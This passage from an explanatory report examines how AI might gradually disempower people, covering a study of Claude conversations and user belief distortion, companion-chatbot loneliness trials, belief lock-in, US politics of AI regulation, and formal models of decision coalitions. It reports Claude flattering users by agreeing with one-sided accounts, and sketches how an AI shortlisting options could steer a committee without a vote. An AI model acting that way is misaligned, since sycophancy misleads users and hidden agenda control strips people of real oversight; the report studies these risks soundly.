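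Many of the summaries resemble the quarrels in Cheng's experiments. When Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, they were most often beliefs about what another person thought or felt, and Claude usually did this by agreeing with the user rather than by making things up. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side of the story, and told users to leave them. It also wrote complete messages for users to send to romantic interests and relatives. Some users sent them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Users generally asked for these judgements and messages, and they seldom objected to the answers.

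Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values, but not when they had apparently adopted false beliefs. Someone who regrets sending a message can report the harm, but people usually don't know when they hold a false belief. Training on approval could therefore reduce bad scripts for such messages somewhat, while rewarding assistants for confirming false beliefs.

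#### Why a low rate can still mean many people

Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs if its rate matched Claude's. Rates per conversation can understate how many people are exposed. A person who had three conversations a day would have about a 56 per cent chance of at least one severe case in a year if such cases occurred at random. The true share of users affected is probably much lower, because severe cases are more common among people in crisis or with a strong attachment to the AI. Sharma and colleagues could not estimate that share because they could not follow users from one conversation to the next.

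The study also found that moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but only among conversations that users chose to rate. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or people with such problems may have started giving more ratings. Anthropic reports that successive Claude models have become less sycophantic, but risky conversations could still become more common if people bring more personal matters to the models.

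Anthropic was studying its own product. Two of the four authors work there, and Claude models classified the conversations, which outsiders can't inspect. More than 95 per cent of the AI's ratings were within one level of a person's rating, but the scale had only four levels, so this was a fairly loose check against human judgement. Anthropic acknowledges that analyses by AI companies often address questions the companies chose themselves, and it has let three outside institutions run studies on Claude data. In the study's favour, its findings are not flattering to Claude, and the researchers published their classification instructions so that other companies could repeat the work.

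### Companions and loneliness

Some people use AI for company as well as advice. This could weaken personal ties even if the AI never flattered anyone, because time spent with a chatbot may replace time with friends. A chatbot could also help people who have nobody to talk to.

The largest trial, by MIT and OpenAI, lasted four weeks and had 981 participants. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked them to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They did not assign how long people talked, beyond the five-minute minimum, and every participant used a chatbot. The findings therefore differ a great deal in strength:

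- **Randomised, with an adjustment:** people who used either voice were slightly less lonely at the end than people who used text (coefficients of −0.04 and −0.03, with loneliness measured from 1 to 4). People given personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics (0.03), but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot (−0.06).
- **Correlation:** people who talked to the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and were more dependent on the chatbot.
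- **Change over time with no comparison:** on average, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The season or the holidays could have caused both changes.

Fang and colleagues took account of participants' initial loneliness, but an event during the trial, such as a break-up, could have made a participant both lonelier and keener to talk to the chatbot.

Even the randomised comparison has a limitation, because the researchers adjusted for how long people talked each day, which averaged 6.2 minutes with the engaging voice and 4.4 minutes with text. This adjustment removes any effect the voice had by encouraging people to talk for longer. The advantages of voice disappeared at high levels of use, but that is again only a correlation.

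*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that, over seven days, participants felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot, and on most days they were less lonely afterwards than a control group. Loneliness also fell in the control group over the week, so comparing only the chatbot users' first and last days would have exaggerated the benefit. The analysis included only people who completed all seven days, which may have left out some who disliked the experience.

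These findings are compatible, because a chatbot can make an evening less lonely and also replace a phone call to a friend. For social fragmentation, the loss of contact matters more than loneliness, since a person who is content with a chatbot and sees nobody has fewer ties to other people without feeling lonely. To measure whether chatbots reduce contact, a trial needs a comparison group that spends the time on something else. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), for instance, the control group played word games while others talked to Replika, a popular companion chatbot.

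The people most at risk may also be rare in general samples. More than 70 per cent of participants in Fang's trial had never used a companion chatbot, and participants averaged about five minutes of use a day. Sharma and colleagues found severe attachment in about 1 Claude conversation in 1,200. In some of these, users described the AI as a spouse and kept files to preserve its "identity". In conversations that showed moderate or severe dependence on Claude, about a quarter of users seemed to have no working support from other people. Most had some support, but with gaps. The study can't show whether the AI widened those gaps or people turned to it because of them.

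### Whether people become more alike

Homogenisation is the convergence of people's ideas, wording or opinions because they rely on the same few AI models. A language model predicts likely continuations of a text, so its suggestions favour common phrases and ideas. A student who uses one to plan an essay may well write a better one. But if thirty students in a class do the same, their essays may all be competent and make the same three arguments, a loss of variety that is visible only when someone compares them.

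The best evidence is about writing. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports three studies in which people's writing became less distinctive when language models were involved, especially on Reddit and in academic papers, and also conveyed less about the writer. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites research showing that AI-assisted texts converge in style even when the models come from different companies, so competition between companies may do little to preserve variety. It also cites evidence that students who enjoyed writing before they used AI tend to add their own thinking to its text, while those who struggled with writing are more likely to use it unchanged.

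People can write in similar ways and still hold different opinions. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), a review, argues that language models make people's perspectives and reasoning more alike as well as their wording, because people who rely on a model's output gradually adopt its patterns. Some experiments have also found that opinions become less varied, but Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that much of this evidence comes from artificial laboratory tasks.

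#### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu and colleagues propose that people and AI models could reinforce each other's beliefs until a whole population settles on a false one. Take a woman who believes, after two good weeks, that a herbal tea prevents her migraines:

1. She mentions the tea in conversations with an assistant, and so do a few other people.
2. The company trains the next version on such conversations, and it tells users that many people find the tea helpful.
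3. She takes this as independent confirmation, although it partly repeats what she said herself, and becomes more confident.
4. She and others now recommend the tea more firmly, and the version after that learns from those statements.

The original evidence is still two good weeks, but everyone has counted it several times. In the researchers' mathematical model, the outcome depends on how much people and the AI trust each other. A trust of 1 means giving the other's belief as much weight as one's own, and a trust of 0.1 means giving it a tenth of that weight. The population locks in on a false belief if

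number of users × the AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1

Below this threshold, people eventually reach the truth. Above it, their confidence multiplies with each round while new evidence accumulates only at a steady rate, so contrary evidence counts for less and less and early mistakes never disappear.

Qiu and colleagues call the condition relatively weak, because with 100 users it requires trust of only a little more than 0.1 on each side. But they note that people give each individual less weight as a group grows, and the same could apply to an AI. If an AI with a million users gave each one a millionth of full weight, the product would equal the users' trust in the AI. Lock-in would then happen only if users trusted the AI's beliefs more than their own. That is a much stronger condition, though some of the Claude users who wrote "you know better than me" might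 meet it. The researchers' model also leaves out fact-checking and conversation between users.

The researchers then used a small language model to simulate 100 users and an AI adviser they trusted. On each of four controversial topics, the users ended up clustered near one extreme. This shows that the loop can work among language models, but the result may not hold for people, because simulated social media users have turned out to be poor stand-ins for real ones.

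They also analysed about 838,000 real conversations with ChatGPT over a year to see whether users' messages about morality, politics and religion became less varied. Variety declined among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of three model updates, as the hypothesis predicts. A separate analysis, which compared each of the most active users with themselves, found changes in the predicted direction on all six measures, but only two were statistically significant.

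The researchers call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. An update might change what people use a chatbot for without changing what they believe, and a message is not always a statement of belief. A randomised trial that varied the chatbot's answers would be a better test.

### Which prediction the evidence favours

There is better causal evidence that AI assistants pull people apart than that they make people more alike. Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned the AI responses and found the same pattern three times, but they studied private conflicts and measured intentions within minutes. The evidence that AI makes people more alike is fairly good for style and much weaker for beliefs. Neither body of evidence supports the claim that assistants have divided whole societies, and none of these studies measured feelings towards political opponents.

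Both predictions can hold because they apply to different kinds of question. Advice on how to structure a report depends mostly on the model, so everyone gets something similar. But when someone asks whether they were right to miss their brother's wedding, the answer depends mostly on their account of events, and the brother would give a different one. Two flatmates who argue about rent could therefore send each other equally calm messages with the same phrases about boundaries, while each becomes more certain that the other is at fault.

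The balance may change as assistants learn more about their users. Qiu and colleagues warn that personalisation would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones, with more answers depending on who is asking. Companies have some control over this. In Cheng's live experiment, changing GPT-4o's instructions was enough to make it challenge people, though they were then less keen to use it again.

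## Whether a divided society loses its ability to govern AI

Even if AI did divide people, they would lose control only if the division also stopped them from limiting AI. Most accounts assert this in a sentence, but it takes several steps:

1. People stop agreeing on basic facts about AI, so they can't agree that it needs limits.
2. They distrust the other side too much to support its proposals, even ones they would otherwise like.
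3. No proposal gets enough votes to become law.
4. Governments fail to enforce the laws that do pass.

Each of these can also happen without division. For example, an agency may fail to enforce a law because it can't hire engineers. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, which is unusually polarised and home to most of the leading AI companies. AI became a national political issue there in 2026.

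### What Democrats and Republicans think about AI

Majorities in both parties want limits on AI. Nearly eight in ten voters consider federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that 66 per cent want more regulation, up six points in under a year, and 12 per cent want less. Many people also share the fear behind accounts of gradual loss of control. In a poll described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad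 for society, oppose more data centers*, 62 per cent saw a high risk that people will lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI.

| View | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the public should come before innovation | 83 | 77 | Fox News, May 2026 |
| AI is developing too fast | 76 | 54 | Labow, September 2026 |
| The country needs more AI regulation | 74 | 61 | Navigator Research, October 2026 |
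| High risk of people losing the ability to decide without AI | 68 | 55 | The Pulse of NH, October 2026 |
| The US should coordinate AI rules with other countries | about 60 | about 40 | Fox News, May 2026 |

The parties are on opposite sides only in the last row. Republicans are also more likely to consider competition with countries like China highly important, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But part of this conflict is within people's own opinions. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans generally want AI development to slow down, but most also think their country must develop AI faster than China. These two wishes would make it hard to write a law even if the public were united.

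Democrats have recently become more worried about AI than Republicans. In 2023, 59 per cent of Republicans and 46 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By June 2026, it was 49 per cent of Republicans and 56 per cent of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). Most of the change came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose by 18 points, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14. Moderates in both parties hardly changed.

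Republicans worried more about AI than Democrats did under Joe Biden, but this reversed under Donald Trump. Trust in government also shifts with the president's party, so some people may be taking their view of AI from their party's leaders. The survey can't confirm this, because the technology and the news about it also changed. If it is right, AI could become as partisan as immigration within a few years. In September 2026, however, neither party had a clear advantage on the issue. On handling AI, one poll gave Republicans a small lead (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*), another gave Democrats a large one (Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*), and 39 per cent in Labow's poll trusted neither party.

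### Whether hostility makes voters tolerate bad government

People who agree on the facts may still reject a law because the other party proposed it, or forgive their own party for abusing its power. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, tested whether voters forgive such abuses by asking Americans to choose between pairs of hypothetical candidates. Some candidates took undemocratic positions, such as ignoring court rulings by judges from the other party or closing polling stations in areas that supported it. Candidates who took these positions lost about 12 per cent of their vote share. Graham and Svolik estimate that only about 3.5 per cent of voters would punish such conduct in realistic contests, where doing so often means voting for the other party. Strong partisans were the least willing to punish it.

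A similar voter might accept an AI system that drew electoral districts or chose whom to audit, as long as it favoured her side. This is an extrapolation, because the candidates' positions did not involve AI. The study also compares strong partisans with weak ones, and the two groups differ in many ways besides how they feel about the other side.

Experiments that change those feelings directly have not supported the theory. In *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability? Maybe Not*, Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023) used an economic game in which a partner from the other party treated participants well or badly. The game changed how participants felt about that party's supporters, but it did not detectably change participants' support for democratic norms, their willingness to hold their own party's politicians to account, or their support for bipartisan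 lawmaking. The last result matters most here because the second step assumes that hostile voters refuse to cooperate.

Voelkel and co-authors (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2023) found much the same with 8,385 participants and three methods of reducing hostility, such as showing friendly exchanges between rival politicians. People felt warmer towards the other side, but there was no compelling evidence that they became less willing to support undemocratic candidates or partisan violence. In a larger study by Voelkel's team (*Science*, 2024), nearly all of the 25 treatments tested reduced animosity, but only a few reduced support for undemocratic practices. Correcting people's mistaken beliefs about what the other side wants was one of the more successful approaches.

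Such mistakes are common. The National Memo's *Beyond Midterm's 'Blue Wave,' Voter Perceptions Of Both Parties Are Changing* (2026) describes an exit poll in which Republicans thought the Democratic Party's top priority was LGBT and transgender policy, though only 7 per cent of Democrats ranked it as a top issue. If feeds weaken cooperation, they may do so more by misinforming people about their opponents, as the Bluesky experiment suggested, than by making them angrier.

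These experiments briefly changed the feelings of people who had been polarised for years. Growing up despising the other party might shape a teenager's political habits in ways that a few minutes of goodwill would not undo. The experiments also leave out politicians, who may refuse to compromise because they fear a few angry primary voters. Still, the experiments make it hard to claim that a country becomes less able to govern itself whenever supporters of different parties like each other less.

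### Passing a federal law

Political scientists disagree about how much polarisation causes deadlock. Sarah Binder uses newspaper editorials to identify the major issues facing each two-year Congress, then checks whether Congress passed laws on them. The share of issues left unresolved has tended to rise as the parties moved apart, and exceeded two-thirds in 2011–12. But David Mayhew found in *Divided We Govern* (1991) that between 1946 and 1990 Congress passed about as many major laws when the parties shared power as when one party controlled the presidency and both chambers. In *The Limits of Party* (2020), James Curry and Frances Lee show that most laws pass with substantial support from both parties, even in recent decades.

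American rules make it easy for a minority to block a law, so a public majority of 66 per cent doesn't guarantee that one will pass. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and overriding a president's veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that from January 2027 Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 in the House. Even if every Democrat supported an AI law, it would need four Republican senators to pass. If Trump vetoed it, it would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans.

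By December 2026, Congress had passed no comprehensive law on AI safety. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported in late September that Congress could plausibly pass, at most, a fairly weak measure on electricity costs before the elections. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI development but had no quick way to do it. Republicans held both chambers and the presidency throughout, so Democratic opposition explains at most part of the inaction.

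The most revealing vote came in July 2025, when the Senate went against the Republican leadership and voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The count probably exaggerates how much the senators agreed, since many join the winning side once the result is clear. The vote also set no limits on AI and only preserved the states' power to act. But it shows that Democrats and Republicans can work together on AI even against the industry's wishes.

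The main federal safety bill also began as a joint effort. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft that would have overridden some state laws for three years. A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July 2026, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill as the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. After the Democrats won the midterms, Trahan rewrote it so that stricter state laws would survive. Obernolte has not signed on, and Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without him.

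This seems to fit the deadlock theory better. A party that is about to take over both chambers has less reason to compromise, although it still needs a Republican president's signature. But the dispute is also about substance, namely whether states may go further than Washington, and it doesn't follow party lines neatly. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who opposes overriding state laws for three years because that is "a lifetime in AI".

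#### The White House accord

Washington's most prominent agreement on AI safety is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The Pulse of NH reports that Trump, who has called warnings about AI a "hoax", described the accord as a "constitution" under which the companies would police themselves.

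The accord is closer to what the president and many of the companies preferred than to public opinion, since majorities in both parties wanted more regulation when the companies signed it. Political division may have made it easier for Trump to ignore those majorities, because few Republicans would vote for a Democrat because of AI policy. But the accord doesn't show that voters were too divided to support a law.

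### Laws in the states and in Europe

States enacted 131 of the 1,134 AI bills they considered in 2025, according to CCIA, a technology trade group. Some state laws apply to the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, and Illinois has passed its own AI law, SB 315. In Connecticut, CCIA opposed a broad AI bill at a hearing and then asked the governor to veto it, but he signed it.

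These laws refute the strong claim that a polarised country can't regulate AI. They are weaker evidence of cooperation, because Democrats controlled both the legislature and the governorship in all four states and could pass laws without Republican support. When each state has one dominant party, state laws may be easier to pass and national laws harder. Republican states are a tougher test. It would be good evidence of cooperation if Utah passed Fiefia's bill, which would have required AI companies to publish safety protocols and protect employees who report problems. He withdrew it in 2026 and plans to try again.

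The European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act in 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, although its members came from dozens of national parties and disagreed about much else. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready, and businesses had pressed for more time. Neither reason depends on hostility between groups of citizens.

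### Keeping and enforcing the rules

A law can be weakened after it passes. Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with a version based mainly on giving people notice. The privacy group EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). When the original law was replaced, Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department had already sued over it, but no court had ruled. Democrats controlled the legislature and the governorship throughout, so partisan deadlock can't explain the change.

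The federal government has tried to weaken state AI laws elsewhere too. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funding. This conflict is partly partisan, and it could make a law less effective even if it remained in force. A state that expects years of litigation may enforce its law cautiously or write weaker rules.

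Enforcement also needs a regulator that both sides accept. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reports that in January 2026, 63 per cent of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, but 57 per cent of Trump's MAGA supporters were confident in it. Those figures might reverse under a Democratic president. Navigator Research found that people most trusted independent experts outside government and industry. An agency run by such experts might keep its public support when the presidency changes hands, at least until one party attacks it.

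### AI in the November 2026 midterms

The 2026 midterms tested whether people who dislike each other's parties can still vote for the same limit. Local ballots included 41 measures on data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI models. The side that wanted restrictions won all but two, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Most Republican voters did not want a data centre in their area, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates (CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026).

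Voters therefore didn't have to like each other, or even change parties, to agree on a restriction. In a local ballot measure, people vote on a single question. When they choose a candidate, they also weigh abortion, taxes and immigration, so a Republican who wants stricter AI rules may vote for someone who opposes them. Polarisation may hinder AI regulation more through this bundling of issues than through any disagreement about AI.

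But restricting a data centre is much easier than restricting AI. Residents can see the building, and many worry that it will raise their electricity bills. They give up very little by refusing it, because they can still use models that run elsewhere. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) adds that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that some only changed zoning or approval rules. None of these measures decides whether a hospital or a welfare office may let an AI model make its decisions.

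It is also easy to exaggerate AI's part in the national result. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. An NBC poll shortly before the election found that only 3 per cent considered AI data centres the country's most important issue. These findings are compatible, because an issue can be a major factor in someone's vote without being the one they consider most important. CBS News (2026) attributed the Democrats' victory mainly to the economy and disapproval of Trump. Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, possibly because their opponents had also turned against data centres.

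The low priority voters give to AI may matter more than polarisation. If most people want AI rules but hardly anyone chooses a candidate because of them, a politician loses little by doing nothing.

### Party division, lobbying or international rivalry

The absence of federal rules has at least three possible explanations, and each predicts something different. If party division were the main cause, rules should pass where one party governs alone and fail where the parties share power. The Democratic states fit this prediction, but the federal government fits it badly, because Republicans controlled it for two years and still passed neither light national rules nor the ban on state laws that their leaders wanted.

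If lobbying were the main cause, rules should fail or shrink where the industry objects, whichever party is in charge. Colorado's retreat is consistent with this, although the lawsuits make it hard to isolate the effect of lobbying. Connecticut's law counts against this explanation. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes how the industry used super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, to try to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed them. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, lost a congressional primary after technology donors spent heavily against him.

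The same spending looked much less powerful by November. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), a newsletter summarising an Intercept analysis, reports that the two biggest networks of AI super PACs spent $50.7 million on primaries, but that only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. The Intercept's own article, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), attributes the change of tactics to a backlash from both parties. Most of the Republicans the super PACs backed lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). AI companies also disagree about regulation, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that a rival network with ties to Anthropic supports stricter rules. Election results may still understate the industry's influence, because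 they don't show when a legislator drops a bill to avoid becoming a target.

If international rivalry were the main cause, governments should resist rules that slow their own companies and welcome rules that slow the rival's. Washington fits this pattern quite well. Trump opposes a slowdown because he says it would give China an advantage, and the leaders of both parties in the House support adding restrictions on chip exports to China to the annual defence bill. Congress can evidently cooperate on AI when a law is expected to hurt a competitor. However, the popularity of the argument about China doesn't prove that rivalry is important, because companies that dislike regulation for ordinary commercial reasons also have an incentive to make that argument.

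Rivalry seems the strongest explanation for Washington, combined with a president who opposes most regulation and an industry with money to spend. Party division contributes by giving Republican lawmakers a reason to follow the president even when their voters want more rules. This judgement rests on a handful of events, and nobody seems to have measured the three causes against each other. Researchers could test it better by comparing similar bills across states and recording who governed, how polarised the legislature was and how much each side spent on lobbying.

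### Disagreement as protection

James Madison argued in *Federalist No. 10* (1787) that a large republic with many competing factions is safer than a small one, because no single faction can easily take it over. The same reasoning applies to AI. A company that wanted to weaken every AI law in America would have to win over Congress and 50 state governments. When Colorado weakened its law, Connecticut and New York did not have to follow. People who disagree also tend to look for faults in each other's plans, including plans to automate a government ministry.

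A united public could give up control just as readily. In October 2001, after the September 11 attacks had sharply raised Americans' trust in their government, the Senate voted 98 to 1 for the Patriot Act, which gave the government much wider surveillance powers. An AI system that ended a pandemic or prevented a war might inspire similar confidence. Krook's well-meaning AI would face the least resistance in a country where everyone agreed it was right. People who got their opinions from the same few models might agree too easily.

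Having many centres of power also makes it harder to pass useful limits on AI. Suppose three bodies must all approve a law and each decides independently. If each has an 80 per cent chance of approving a useful limit, it passes only about 51 per cent of the time. The same rule guards against harm, since a dangerous transfer of power to AI that each body has a 50 per cent chance of approving would pass only 12.5 per cent of the time.

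Which of these matters more depends on what happens when no law passes. If an AI system needed a new law before it could set hospital budgets, deadlock would keep people in charge of them. But in most areas, companies and agencies can start using AI without asking a legislature, so they can keep handing decisions to it during a deadlock. The protection Madison described works much better against a bad law than against thousands of separate purchases of AI systems, which need no law.

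Pluralism also requires people to keep bargaining. Two parties that argue about AI audits and then compromise are using their disagreement well. But if they would rather have no law than one that gives the other side credit, having many centres of power provides little protection.

Fragmentation can contribute to loss of control, mainly by making national laws harder to pass and by letting politicians ignore what their own voters want on AI. But a united country could also lose control through rivalry with other countries or enthusiasm for a useful AI system, and Colorado's retreat shows that a law can be weakened without partisan deadlock. Fragmentation also does not guarantee loss of control. Deeply polarised Americans have passed state laws on AI, kept Congress from banning such laws and voted across party lines to restrict data centres.

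The contribution could grow if the partisan gap in concern about AI keeps widening. The laws passed so far are also fairly easy ones. Most require developers to publish plans, report incidents or notify the public, and few would make an organisation give up an AI system that saves it money. Whether a divided country could pass that kind of law remains largely untested.

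## How control could pass to AI systems unnoticed, and how to measure it

An organisation can usually hand a task to an AI system without a new law, so much of a transfer of control could happen without a vote and with little publicity. People might know about every AI system their government uses and still not realise how little its officials decide.

### Why people might not notice

Each delegation can be reasonable by itself, partly because it relies on a human check somewhere else. Suppose a welfare office lets software draft its decisions because caseworkers read every draft. Later it gives caseworkers less time for each case, expecting an appeals panel to catch mistakes. The panel then starts using software to reject weak appeals because a caseworker has already looked at them. Each manager relied on a check that another was weakening, and no single decision ended human control.

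Benefits to individuals can also hide a loss to society. In a formal model summarised by MIT, people who get good information from AI put less effort into learning, and that effort helps maintain the general knowledge everyone relies on. In the model, modestly accurate AI can leave society better off, but very accurate AI leaves it worse off. The model also has a critical threshold of general knowledge, but a theoretical result can't show whether any real society is near one.

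Prosperity could make lost influence harder to see. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an outcome in which people remain numerous and well off but permanently lose any meaningful say over the direction of civilisation. Incomes and hospital waiting times could improve while this happened. The paper counts people as disempowered only if they lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it, which excludes dependence and temporary delegation. Heavy use of AI therefore doesn't by itself show that people have lost control.

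People may also come to expect less human involvement. A 25-year-old who has never had a person decide her benefit claim may be as satisfied with the system as her father was at her age. A survey that measures only satisfaction could therefore show no change while human influence halves. Factual questions are more useful, such as whether she could get a person to reconsider her claim and whether that person could overrule the software.

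There is also no comparison world in which the same society never adopted AI. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows why this matters. It defines a person's loss roughly as:

loss = what the person could have achieved alone − what the person achieves with the AI's advice

If a woman could have achieved 70 points' worth of her goals alone and achieves 60 with an AI adviser, her loss is 10. If she achieves 80 with the adviser, her loss is −10, meaning she gains 10 points. But after years of using the adviser, she can observe only her score with it, not the score she would have achieved alone. The paper measures both scores against her original goals and leaves cases where the AI changes what she wants to later work.

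Finally, people can't notice that an option is missing if they never saw it. Boudreaux says in *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, an interview RAND published, that the options an AI system excludes "are just not there anymore".

People do sometimes notice when decisions have been delegated to automated systems. Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* describes how the Dutch government used such systems to check welfare benefits with minimal human involvement. The checks led to false fraud accusations against more than 20,000 families, and the scandal contributed to the government's resignation in 2021. But the families knew something was wrong because the accusations were false, and a system that made few obvious mistakes would give people much less reason to investigate.

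### Counting decisive coalitions

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in the RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, propose a way to track who makes decisions. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into a decision. A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a decision, and it is minimal if it needs every member to be decisive. The idea resembles the games that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley studied at RAND in *Simple Games* (1954), in which every coalition either wins outright or has no power at all.

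Moon and Boudreaux suggest three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition, including how many of their members are human. They also identify three ways in which AI can reduce human agency:

- **Human disenfranchisement:** fewer people take part in decisions.
- **AI enfranchisement:** AI systems gain decision-making power and become members of decisive groups.
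- **AI agenda control:** AI systems influence which options reach the people who decide.

For example, a planning committee with five members decides by majority, so any three members can settle a decision, and there are ten ways to choose those three. The table shows how the counts change as AI systems replace people on the committee.

| AI members | Wholly human minimal coalitions | Mixed | Wholly AI |
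|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

On a five-seat committee that decides by majority vote, any of ten groups of three people can form a majority. Replacing one person with an AI system leaves only four such groups, although people still hold four of the five seats. With two AI members, the three people can outvote them only if they all agree. If the AI members always vote together and each person independently is equally likely to vote either way, the AI members' side wins seven times out of eight. Two human allies who always voted together would have the same advantage. Division among the people therefore matters well before AI systems have a majority, which makes the argument about social fragmentation precise, at least for a small committee.

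Disenfranchisement leaves every coalition wholly human, but there are fewer coalitions and far fewer people have a say. If the town cuts the committee from five people to three and adds no AI members, any two people can decide, so there are three minimal coalitions. If it keeps only one person, that person is the only minimal coalition.

Moon and Boudreaux also describe a terminal state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices, and they suggest that institutions monitor how close they are to it. That description also fits five people who must agree unanimously on everything, so it also matters who is in the coalition. A society could also lose control long before it reached the terminal state. If AI systems held all five seats on a committee that decides by majority vote, there would still be ten minimal coalitions, but none would include a person.

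### Agenda control

Now suppose all five members are human again, but they have five possible sites for a new clinic and ask an AI system for a shortlist of two. All ten minimal coalitions are still wholly human. Suppose also that a majority prefers site A to each of the others, B to C, D and E, C to D and E, and D to E. The AI system can choose from ten possible shortlists:

- Site A wins on the four shortlists that include it.
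- Site B wins on three.
- Site C wins on two.
- Site D wins on one.
- Site E never wins.

The AI system can therefore get any site except E without casting a vote. To get D, it offers a shortlist of D and E, and the members freely choose D. The result is the same even if all five members rank the sites identically. Unity helps people outvote AI members, but it doesn't protect them against agenda control if nobody checks the shortlist.

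Counting the people on the committee wouldn't reveal any of this. An auditor could instead check how many of the ten pairs of sites the members had a chance to choose between, and would find only one. To check whether the missing options mattered, the town could have a few people draw up their own shortlists for a random sample of decisions, without seeing the AI system's choices. If the committee often preferred a site that only the people had suggested, the AI system would be affecting the outcomes. This would take some staff time, but it would reveal options that the committee otherwise couldn't know it had lost.

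### What the coalition counts leave out

The counts don't show who instructs the AI systems. If the mayor can rewrite the instructions of three AI members, the mayor controls the committee, even though the table records only one wholly AI coalition and no wholly human ones. People would then have lost influence to another person rather than to AI, which calls for a different remedy. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) warns that a few companies' models could come to make decisions that millions of people used to make, and that this could concentrate power in a small group or move it away from humans entirely.

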